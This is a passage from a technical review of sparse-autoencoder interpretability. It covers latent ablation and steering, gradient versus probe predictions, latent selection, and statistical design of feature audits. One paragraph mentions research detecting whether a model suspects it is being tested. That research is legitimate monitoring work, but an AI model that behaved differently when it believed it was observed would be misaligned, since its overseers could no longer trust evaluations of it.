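Ablating the selected latents did more damage than ablating the controls in all 12 cases. This is strong evidence that the sets contribute to these tasks, since the controls account for the number of latents and how active they were, but it doesn't show that each latent is necessary. The sets also aren't specific to one task. The reported overlap for TopK implies that four of the five copying latents were also among the nine for Word Content, so they probably support something the two tasks share, such as looking up earlier text.

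### One direction, many effects

Hoang and colleagues then asked whether removing the same latent has the same effect each time. They removed one latent at a time, on up to 64 prompts where it fired, and recorded the change in every token's logit. Here they compared two reconstructions, with and without the latent. They scaled each vector of logit changes to length 1, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the cosines between all pairs:

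$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A latent counted as having one consistent output direction if $C$ was at least 0.80. The value-like latents came from a search for the latents needed to change a city's country, and the table includes only those with enough measurable effects:

| Latents | Number | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) |
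| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
| Pointer-like and translation, all SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |

The last row counts a latent once for every task that selected it. Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few directions, but they were no more likely to have a single consistent one. Most of the remaining latents had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

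The threshold of 0.80 is strict. When the average cosine between pairs of effects is $C$, the average cosine between one effect and the mean direction is about $\sqrt{C}$. A latent with $C = 0.5$ would fail the test, although its effects would have an average cosine of about 0.71 with their mean. So the table shows that near-identical effects are rare, but many more latents could have a useful average effect. Hoang and colleagues also infer that steering along one fixed direction will often be unreliable. That is plausible, but they measured removal at natural strengths, and strong steering might have different effects. The results cover one layer of one model and SAEs of one size.

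It may seem odd that a fixed decoder direction can have such varied effects. The edit itself always points the same way, along $-d$. For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately

$$\Delta(x) \approx -f\,J(x)\,d$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. This matrix depends on the context, because attention weights depend on the other tokens, neurons switch on and off, and normalisation depends on the whole activation. An impure decoder direction can't cause the variation by itself, since its impurity is the same every time.

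A minimal model of copying makes this concrete. Let a latent write a signal $s$ that means "copy", and let the logit of token $t$ be

$$\ell_t = s\,m_t$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for the word to be copied and 0 for all others. If every prompt has a different answer, removing the latent lowers a different logit each time. These effects are all at right angles, so $C$ is zero, even though the latent is essential in every prompt. A researcher who tracked the logit of one fixed word across these prompts would find almost no average effect. Tracking the logit of the correct answer in each prompt would reveal the full contribution.

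## Predicting an intervention's effect from activations, gradients and outputs

Steering or ablating every latent in a dictionary takes too long, so researchers shortlist latents first. They usually rank latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour across ordinary prompts, using a correlation, a difference between group averages or a simple regression. This finds latents associated with the behaviour, but intervening on them may not change it.

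A latent can correlate strongly with a behavior even if adding its decoder direction doesn't change that behavior. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model so that a number in the system prompt sets how anxious its replies sound, from calm at 0.1 to worried at 0.9. A latent that fires in proportion to the number would correlate almost perfectly with the anxiety of the replies, but it may represent only the size of the number. Adding its decoder direction while the model generates its reply may not affect how the model turns the number into a writing style. A latent for worry itself could be much better for steering, even if it follows the setting less closely.

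### When activations can't settle the question

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen, October 2026) reduces the problem to two coordinates. The activation is $H = (X, X)$, where $X$ varies between prompts, and the output is $F(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. Because the coordinates are always equal, a probe that regresses the output on the first coordinate fits perfectly, with a slope of 1. It predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0 because the output does not depend on that coordinate.

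More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, because the function $x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$ gives the same outputs on this data for any number $t$, but the edit has an effect of $t$ under that function.

The general result works the same way. Suppose an intervention changes $H$ to $H + \Delta(H)$, with an average edit of $\bar u = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$. Let $V$ be the space spanned by all the differences between activations in the data. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any observed activation $x_0$, and define

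$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_0)$$

The extra term is zero on every observed activation, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ fit the data equally well. But the average effect of the edit differs between them by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. If any part of $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the average effect any value. No statistic based only on activations and outputs can then determine the effect's size or sign.

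The proof assumes that the functions are smooth, that the edits and gradients have finite mean squares, and that the intervention leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. It also assumes that adding a linear term to a possible response function gives another possible response function. The conclusion would not apply if a researcher had independent grounds for ruling out $F_\zeta$.

How much this matters in practice depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length. Each group in the evaluation data had at most 11 prompts, so $V$ had at most 10 dimensions, and more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside $V$. Larger groups would probably lower that figure, but the probe could still be wrong for other reasons.

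### What the gradient adds

Anyone who has the model's weights can measure its sensitivity directly by computing the gradient $\nabla F(H)$, which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as the average product of the edit and the gradient:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

In the two-coordinate example the edit is $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(0,1)$, so the attribution is 0, which is correct.

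They then prove that the gap between the probe's prediction $\rho$ and the attribution always splits into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

In each of these examples only one term is nonzero:

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
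| Omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature, because the probe fits a straight line across prompts. For example, the line through $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ has a slope of 1, but the curve $y = x^3$ has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term arises because the probe attributes to one score the effects of everything that varies with it, while the edit changes only some of those things. This is again the difference between a filter and a pattern. The same problem occurs across token positions. For example, a probe that uses only the last token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires only on earlier tokens.

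The covariance term matters for ablation because ablation makes the largest edits where the latent is most active. If the model is also most sensitive there, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity underestimates the average effect. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance term is zero.

In the last example, setting the activation to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the other half, so the true average effect is −½. The probe predicts this correctly, but the attribution is twice the true size. An attribution scales up the effect of a tiny edit to full size, and here the slope is smaller for part of the way from 2 to 0. Attributions therefore need to be checked against real interventions.

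### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran these checks on four models, with one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's main language, giving the last letter of a word and subtracting two-digit numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They shortlisted latents with FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance that uses only activations and outputs, and fitted a probe to each latent's decoder direction at the last token.

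The second column below gives the median size of the attribution as a share of the probe's coefficient when steering. The others compare predictions with the measured effects of ablating single latents, first by sign, for ablations that had any effect, and then by correlation:

| Model | Attribution / probe coefficient | Correct sign, gradient / probe | Correlation, gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
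| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% / 22% | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% / 17% | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% / 35% | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The probe's sign scores are worse than chance because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. The low scores therefore mostly reflect missing predictions rather than reversed ones. Averaging over all prompt positions nearly eliminated these zero predictions, but the averaged probes still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. The correlations are a fairer summary, and they also show that on the Gemma models the gradient predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size.

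For steering, the gradient is almost guaranteed to predict the effect of small steps, because it is by definition the rate of change as the step size approaches zero. In 380 tests on the latents with the largest probe coefficients, the attribution was always closer than the probe to the measured effect, and the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 130 to 400. But the median steering step in these tests changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

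The attribution was less accurate for larger pushes. When the push equalled the latent's maximum activation, the attribution had the correct sign for about 95% to 98% of the shortlisted latents, but was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of them. At five times the maximum, it was that far off for 65% to 74%. Practical steering often uses pushes in or beyond this range, as it did with the Eiffel Tower and Golden Gate Bridge latents. Guo and colleagues pushed only the last token of the prompt, whereas most steering experiments edit every token.

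They planned the comparisons in the table before computing the results, but designed the larger pushes, the averaged probes and the comparisons of selection methods after seeing the aggregate results.

#### Choosing latents by attribution

One post hoc example shows why the choice of ranking matters. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task changed the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this case with a rule that required attribution to do well, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

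A broader test covered 28 combinations of model and task. With pushes equal to the maximum activation, attribution identified the shortlisted latent with the largest steering effect per unit of push in 16 combinations, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. Choosing at random would identify it in about 3. With pushes of five times the maximum, attribution identified it in only 5.

They also used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated those sets on new prompts. Attribution's sets had larger average effects than those chosen by correlations, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They had larger average effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the uncertainty interval for the average difference included zero, and FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because it chose the sets with the largest predicted ablation effect.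 A large effect on the answer may also come from general damage rather than a useful change.

### Measuring the output directly

A short trial run can replace the gradient for predicting an intervention's effect. Arad and colleagues, who described the "primary" and "hair" latents, list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes when projected onto the vocabulary. Their input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent by ten times the strongest latent activation at that point. The score is roughly the increase in probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, so a latent scores near 1 if amplifying it makes one of the listed tokens almost certain.

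They scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third this was reversed, and few latents scored high on both. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the listed tokens, while random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the outcome use the same 20 tokens.

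*AxBench* is a more independent test because a judge rates the text for a separately labelled concept. On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues get their "2–3x" improvement by comparing their filtered latents with the SAE scores published in *AxBench*, which were lower than those of their own unfiltered latents. Dropping a latent also drops its concept, so the filtered average appears to cover fewer concepts than the scores of the competing methods. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

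Evidence that a latent changes the output doesn't guarantee that it can be used for steering. Khan and colleagues selected the 300 latents that fired more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discarded those that barely changed the next-token probabilities when clamped. Steering with some of the remaining latents still required a larger coefficient than any tested. This was true of 2.7% of them at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% at layer 36.

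#### Labels based on the output

The same information can improve labels. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each latent in three ways: from the texts that activate it most, from its vocabulary projection, and from the tokens whose logits change most when it is amplified on 32 random prompts. They tested SAE latents from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with neurons from the chat version of the Llama model.

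Each label went through two tests. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw text steered with the latent and text steered with two random ones, and had to pick which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

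Labels from activating text did better on the input test, while labels from the vocabulary projection and from amplification did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge picked the right text for 49% of labels from activating text, 57% from the vocabulary projection and 55% from amplification. Combining the sources worked best on both tests, beating the best single source by 6 to 10 percentage points on Gemma.

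A combined label can help predict what steering with a latent will do. For example, one latent fires on text about business competition but promotes words about war, which makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who knew only the activating text would expect steering to produce business writing.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Many people choose an SAE because its latents have good label scores. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such SAEs also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, covering five types and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability with detection scores and steering with *AxBench*'s scoring method.

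The SAEs' rankings by interpretability and by steering performance agreed weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and it disappeared in the densest ones. These figures compare whole SAEs, but most experimenters have to choose between latents from the same dictionary. The figures don't measure whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in that case.

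Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way to select latents. They amplify a latent and record how much the average log-probability of the model's top next tokens changes, in either direction. A large change means that the latent makes the model much more or much less certain. Average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
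| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains calculated from these averages are 41%, 37% and 13%. The method also isn't purely predictive, because after ranking the latents, they steered with several groups of them and kept the best group for each SAE. This selection could inflate the result.

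They claim that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective latents, based on a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its *percentage improvement* from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so this correlation could be near zero even if interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection.

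### Using the geometry of the dictionary

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried to predict, without a trial intervention, how cleanly a latent would steer. It used properties such as how much other decoder directions crowd the latent's own, how often the latent fires together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits. The study covered 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

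Duan measured two kinds of side effect, stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently steering changes the logits in the same direction across contexts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that shift noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. Averaged over eight measures of this kind, the forecasts had a higher rank correlation with the results than forecasts from firing frequency alone, by 0.39 on GPT-2, 0.42 on Pythia, 0.19 on Gemma and 0.45 on Llama.

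The practical benefit was smaller. Duan used the forecasts to pick "clean" and "messy" latents from a held-out pool and steered with both on new text:

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
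| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and the most informative property differed between models, so a rule fitted to one SAE can't simply be reused on another. Stability was low in the two larger models even for the "clean" latents, which fits the earlier finding that a latent's effects vary with context. Duan also added each decoder direction only once, at the last token, which is far weaker than most steering that visibly changes text. When Duan doubled the strength on GPT-2, the advantage in collateral shrank.

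Comparing directions can also help find latents that a ranking by activations misses. After feature splitting, some of a concept's latents can rank low because they rarely fire, even though their directions would help with steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts with the top-ranked latents, adds latents from a wider pool whose directions are most similar to theirs, and weights each addition by its highest cosine similarity with a top-ranked latent.

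They applied this to four existing ranking methods and three tasks: reducing toxicity, changing sentiment, and controlling whether a model follows its context or its memory when the two conflict. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity on Llama-2-7B. On Gemma-3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 2.75 points.

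Similarity did matter, since adding neighbours worked better than adding random latents from the pool. But latents with similar directions don't always have related labels. In the toxicity task on Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues list a latent for strong frustration or anger that has a neighbour for profanity, with a cosine of only 0.20. A latent for differing perspectives in relationships had a closer neighbour, at 0.44, but that neighbour was labelled as technical errors in programming.

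## How to design and report a feature audit

A feature audit tests the claims behind a label on data that played no part in choosing the latent or writing the label. The checks vary widely in cost. One pass over a body of text gives the activations of every latent in a dictionary, whereas steering requires new text for each latent, strength and control. A sensible audit therefore runs from cheap checks to costly ones:

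1. State the claim and the results that would refute it.
2. Choose the latents before seeing any results.
3. Split the data, so that different texts serve for selection and testing.
4. Test the code on features planted by hand.
5. Measure how often the latent fires on positives, near misses and ordinary text.
6. Record the signed match with the target direction.
7. Ablate the latent and compare the effect with that of matched latents.
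8. Steer in both directions at several strengths, compare with random directions of the same norm, and measure coherence.

No published study has tested this sequence as a whole. Several studies use or recommend particular steps, and the other steps follow from the errors described in earlier sections.

### Claims, samples and splits

A label such as "legal contracts" is too vague to refute. A testable detection claim would be that the latent fires on at least 70% of passages about contracts, and that at least 80% of its firings are on such passages. A contribution claim needs an output measure and a smallest effect worth reporting, because with enough prompts even a trivial effect differs reliably from zero. A control claim needs a set of prompts, a range of strengths and a limit on how much the text may degrade. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed their rule for coherent switches in advance,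 and it excluded one of their own leading examples, which they might otherwise have counted.

Bal recommends choosing tests that fit the intended use, since monitoring and steering depend on different claims. Bal also recommends repeating the tests whenever the SAE is retrained, because the results apply only to the dictionary that was tested.

The way researchers choose latents determines what the results describe. A random sample supports claims about the whole dictionary. With 100 latents, the margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 10 percentage points. Researchers studying one concept can instead choose latents by a written rule, such as taking the five that best predict the concept on the selection data, and report all five.

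Separate test data matter because searching a large dictionary finds strong associations by chance. Suppose a researcher measures how 16,384 latents correlate with a behaviour over 100 prompts, and none of the latents has anything to do with it. If the latents are independent, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.4 in absolute value. The latent that produced it has an expected correlation of zero on new prompts.

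In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. They used the evaluation prompts to set the size of their steering steps, so they call the steering comparisons descriptive. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one set of events, retests the association on another, and then checks selectivity and causal relevance under fixed rules. It also fits a linear probe to the full activation as a baseline, which indicates how much information a single latent leaves out.

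In language data, sentences from the same document or template are often near-copies, so each document or template should stay entirely on one side of the split.

### Code faults and planted features

Faulty code often gives plausible results. A planted feature is a direction that the tester puts into a tiny model, or into a real model's activations, so the right answer is known in advance. Four faults that corrupt directions each need a different test:

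| Fault | What goes wrong | Planted-feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or hook (the point where the code reads or edits activations) | The SAE receives activations from a neighbouring point, which may be similar enough to look right | Add a known vector at the documented point. The captured activation must change by exactly that vector |
| Activation scaling not undone | Edits have the wrong size and sometimes the wrong direction | Build a two-dimensional SAE with different scales for the two coordinates. Ablating its latent must remove the whole planted vector |
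| Transposed or swapped matrix | The code takes an encoder direction, or a slice across many latents, for a decoder direction | Plant a latent with encoder direction $(1,-1)$ and decoder direction $(1,0)$. Steering must add $(1,0)$ |
| SAE from a different model version | The feature may have moved, so the latent misses it or writes something else | Plant a feature along $(1,0)$ in one toy model and $(0,1)$ in another. The first model's SAE must fail on the second model |

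Scaling errors are easy to mistake for null results. Suppose a library divides activations by 20 before encoding them. A latent with an activation of 3 contributes 60 units on the model's scale. If the code doesn't multiply by 20, it subtracts only 3 units, and the researcher may conclude that the latent hardly matters. Scaling each coordinate separately would also change the direction, as described earlier.

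The matrix test should use more latents than dimensions. If the two numbers are equal, a transposed matrix still has the right shape and raises no error.

Planted features can't establish which layer or model version a downloaded SAE was trained on. To check the layer, the tester can compare the SAE's explained variance at neighbouring points with the published figure. To make the version checkable, the SAE's developer can store the model's activations on a few reference prompts, which the loaded model must reproduce. Auditors may also deliberately use an SAE on a different version of the model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, applied SAEs trained on base models to two of their three chat models. An audit that does this should report the explained variance on both versions.

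Bal's audit package has 37 tests. Some check cases small enough to work out by hand. For example, a latent that never fires must return both an ablation effect of exactly zero and a firing fraction of zero, so that nobody mistakes an inactive latent for one with a weak effect. Others use random inputs, and a final group trains the toy model from scratch and checks that the audit recovers the known results. A permanent test checks for the sign error described earlier.

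### Measuring firing and recording the sign

Positive examples should come from a source that doesn't depend on the latent, such as documents that people have tagged by topic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to add more. A language model writes texts similar to those that activate the latent, and the auditor measures how reliably the latent fires on them. This method doesn't need a written label for the latent. But because the new texts are modeled on ones the latent already fires on, they may leave out cases it misses entirely, such as misses caused by feature absorption.

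Near misses should closely resemble the positives. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects negative sentences by their similarity to the positives and reports that these are better at refuting labels, which tend to be too broad.

Ordinary text is necessary because precision depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of passages with the feature and 1% of those without it. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is about 99%. If only one passage in 1,000 has the feature, precision falls to

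$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 7\%$$

so 93% of its firings would be false alarms.

For some labels, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, nobody can mark the positives with certainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied this example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a different tool, which translates activations into text. They found more signs of suspicion on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and fewer after they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The same comparisons would work for a latent, but they test only whether its activations vary as expected between groups of inputs.

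The signed match takes almost no extra work once the target direction exists. The record should include the cosine with its sign, how the target was estimated, and any scaling of the activations. A high cosine is weaker evidence in a poor SAE. Among Bal's matched latents that fired, the cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity correlated at 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one.

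### Testing the interventions

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) is the best example of a controlled ablation audit. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for labelling latents and 20% for testing interventions. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired. A latent passed the descriptive test if that token was more than four times as common there as it was overall.

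The researchers first ran the test on 16 candidates that should fail, including random directions and scrambled latents, and all of them failed. They then ablated the 150 most strongly associated latents from each SAE, one at a time. They counted a label as supported if the loss rose at least 1.96 standard errors more where the labelled token came next than elsewhere. Each latent had three controls with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels.

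Ablation supported the labels of 45% of the 405 testable latents, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The labels were therefore informative about the latents' effects, but more than half of the labels that passed the descriptive test lacked support from ablation.

Some of those failures could occur because the test is insensitive. To check, the researchers ablated directions built from the gradient of the labelled token's logit, which should affect that token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, but supported only 40% of the real latents and none of the controls. Missed clear effects therefore explain few of the failures in that model, though the test could still miss weak effects. In Pythia-410M, the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so failures are hard to interpret. Activating latents where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels,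 and 70% of the labels passed at least one of the two interventions.

The test split also has to be large enough to include enough examples of rare tokens. In this study, 191 of the 600 selected latents, almost a third, dropped out because their token was too rare in the test data. Setting aside more text for rare labels would have been better than losing those latents.

Steering tests should use both positive and negative doses, set as fractions of the median activation norm and increased until the text breaks down. Steering with random directions of the same norm measures the effect of the push's size alone. The number of random directions limits how strong the conclusion can be. If there were no real difference, a latent would still beat all of 20 random directions with a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. With the 50 directions that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used at their main strength,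 the probability is about 2%.

The coherence measure should detect recycled phrases as well as repeated words. Raters, whether people or models, should not know which condition each completion came from.

### How much a sample can show

Bal presented each feature to the SAE 500 times, and some matched latents never fired. If a latent fires with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of no firing in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% bound:

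$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a feature fires on none of 500 trials, the upper limit on its true firing rate is about 0.6%, so "never fires" is a fair summary. Bal's GPT-2 census had only eight positive prompts per concept, which is too few to support that summary, because no firing on eight prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

The trials also have to be independent, and completions from the same prompt are not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took 12 completions from each of eight prompts and found disclaimers in 87.5% of the 96. Treating the completions as independent gives a 95% interval of 79.4% to 92.7%. When they resampled whole prompts, the interval was 77.1% to 96.9%, about as wide as 43 independent completions would give. Even this interval may be too narrow, since eight prompts give a poor estimate of how much prompts vary. Adding prompts therefore usually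 improves precision more than adding completions per prompt.

Testing many latents can produce many false positives. If none of 16,384 latents has a real effect, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 164 of them. If 50 have real effects and the test detects them all, it will flag about 213, of which 77% will be false positives. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the latents selected.

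#### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a method called knockoffs to this problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but it is built without using the labels, so it adds no information about them.

Enkhbayar tested which latents in Pythia-70M help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. A regression received both the real activations and the copies. Each latent's score is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

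$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects every latent with a score of at least $t$, using the lowest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

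where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. With $q = 10\%$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 latents. This implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores, since $12/129$ is below 10% and $13/129$ is above it.

The guarantee requires copies with the right distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, and SAE activations are far from Gaussian. One of the three highest-scoring latents was exactly zero on all but 5.2% of inputs, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. The method may therefore have missed its 10% target. Even with perfect copies, the 10% would apply only to the average over many repetitions, so Enkhbayar's suggested wording, that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false, is too strong.

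Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a latent can go unselected if the sample is too small or if other latents carry the same information. The study also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which excluded rare ones. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, the method tests association, not causal importance.

#### Tests that allow early stopping

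Ablations take a lot of compute, but checking the results as they come in and stopping once they look convincing raises the false positive rate of ordinary tests. If there is no effect, someone who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

An e-value avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that, in that case, the number is unlikely to be large. For example, the chance that it reaches 20 is at most $1/20$, or 5%.

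One way to build an e-value is to bet against the claim of no effect. Suppose that, if a latent has no special role, ablating it is as likely to hurt the correct answer more than ablating a matched latent as to hurt it less. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 each time the latent's ablation does more harm and by 0.5 each time it does less. With no real difference, the average multiplier is 1. If the latent's ablation does more harm on 16 of 20 prompts, the stake becomes

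$$1.5^{16} \times 0.5^{4} \approx 41$$

which is above 20. A result called Ville's inequality guarantees that, without a real effect, the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any point.

E-values are also easy to combine. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives an example with two laboratories whose e-values are 7.3 and 8.7. If their data are independent, they can multiply the two to get 63.5, which passes the threshold of 20. If the data overlap, they can still use the average, but it is only 8.0 and does not pass.

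*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) builds its tests from paired ablations. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The paper controls the false discovery rate across latents with a procedure called e-BH. With 89 candidates and a 5% target, e-BH can select six latents only if each has an e-value of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05) \approx 297$.

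On GPT-2 small, six latents passed Khera's ablation tests, and five of them had published interpretations that fitted the task. The tests made no false discoveries in ten runs on synthetic data with known answers. Knockoffs with a Gaussian model selected none of the 89 latents, but this may be a result of the knockoff formula rather than the data. The formula's numerator is at least 1, so with a 5% target the method must select either no latents or at least 20. If Khera used that formula at 5%, knockoffs could not have selected exactly six. The two methods also test different claims, since knockoffs test for association and Khera's tests measure the effect of ablation. Neither estimates what a particular steering edit would do, as Guo and colleagues point out.

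### Levels of validation

Bal arranges the evidence for a latent in four levels:

| Test | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with a known or estimated direction | The decoder direction lines up with the target | Whether the latent ever fires on the feature |
| Firing fraction | The latent fires when the feature is present | Whether it also fires on other things |
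| Ablation specificity | Removing the latent affects the feature's output more than other outputs | What steering does, and whether the result holds on other kinds of text |
| Steering specificity with the correct sign | Pushing along the direction moves the feature's output | Whether the latent fires on the feature or contributes to it |

A latent can pass the last of these levels and fail the two before it, as Bal's own opposite pairs did, even though Bal describes the levels as increasing in causal strength. Reporting the four results separately is therefore safer than giving a latent one overall grade. Bal also treats ablation specificity as validation for monitoring, but it isn't enough for a monitor because it doesn't limit false alarms. Step 5 tests for these with near misses and ordinary text.

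For interventions, Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the gradient's prediction with an interval from held-out prompts, and how much of the edit lies outside the variation in the observed activations.

### Two kinds of reproduction

A result is byte-exact if a second run produces an identical file. Bal checks this by comparing the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints of their contents. This standard is hard to meet because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6.

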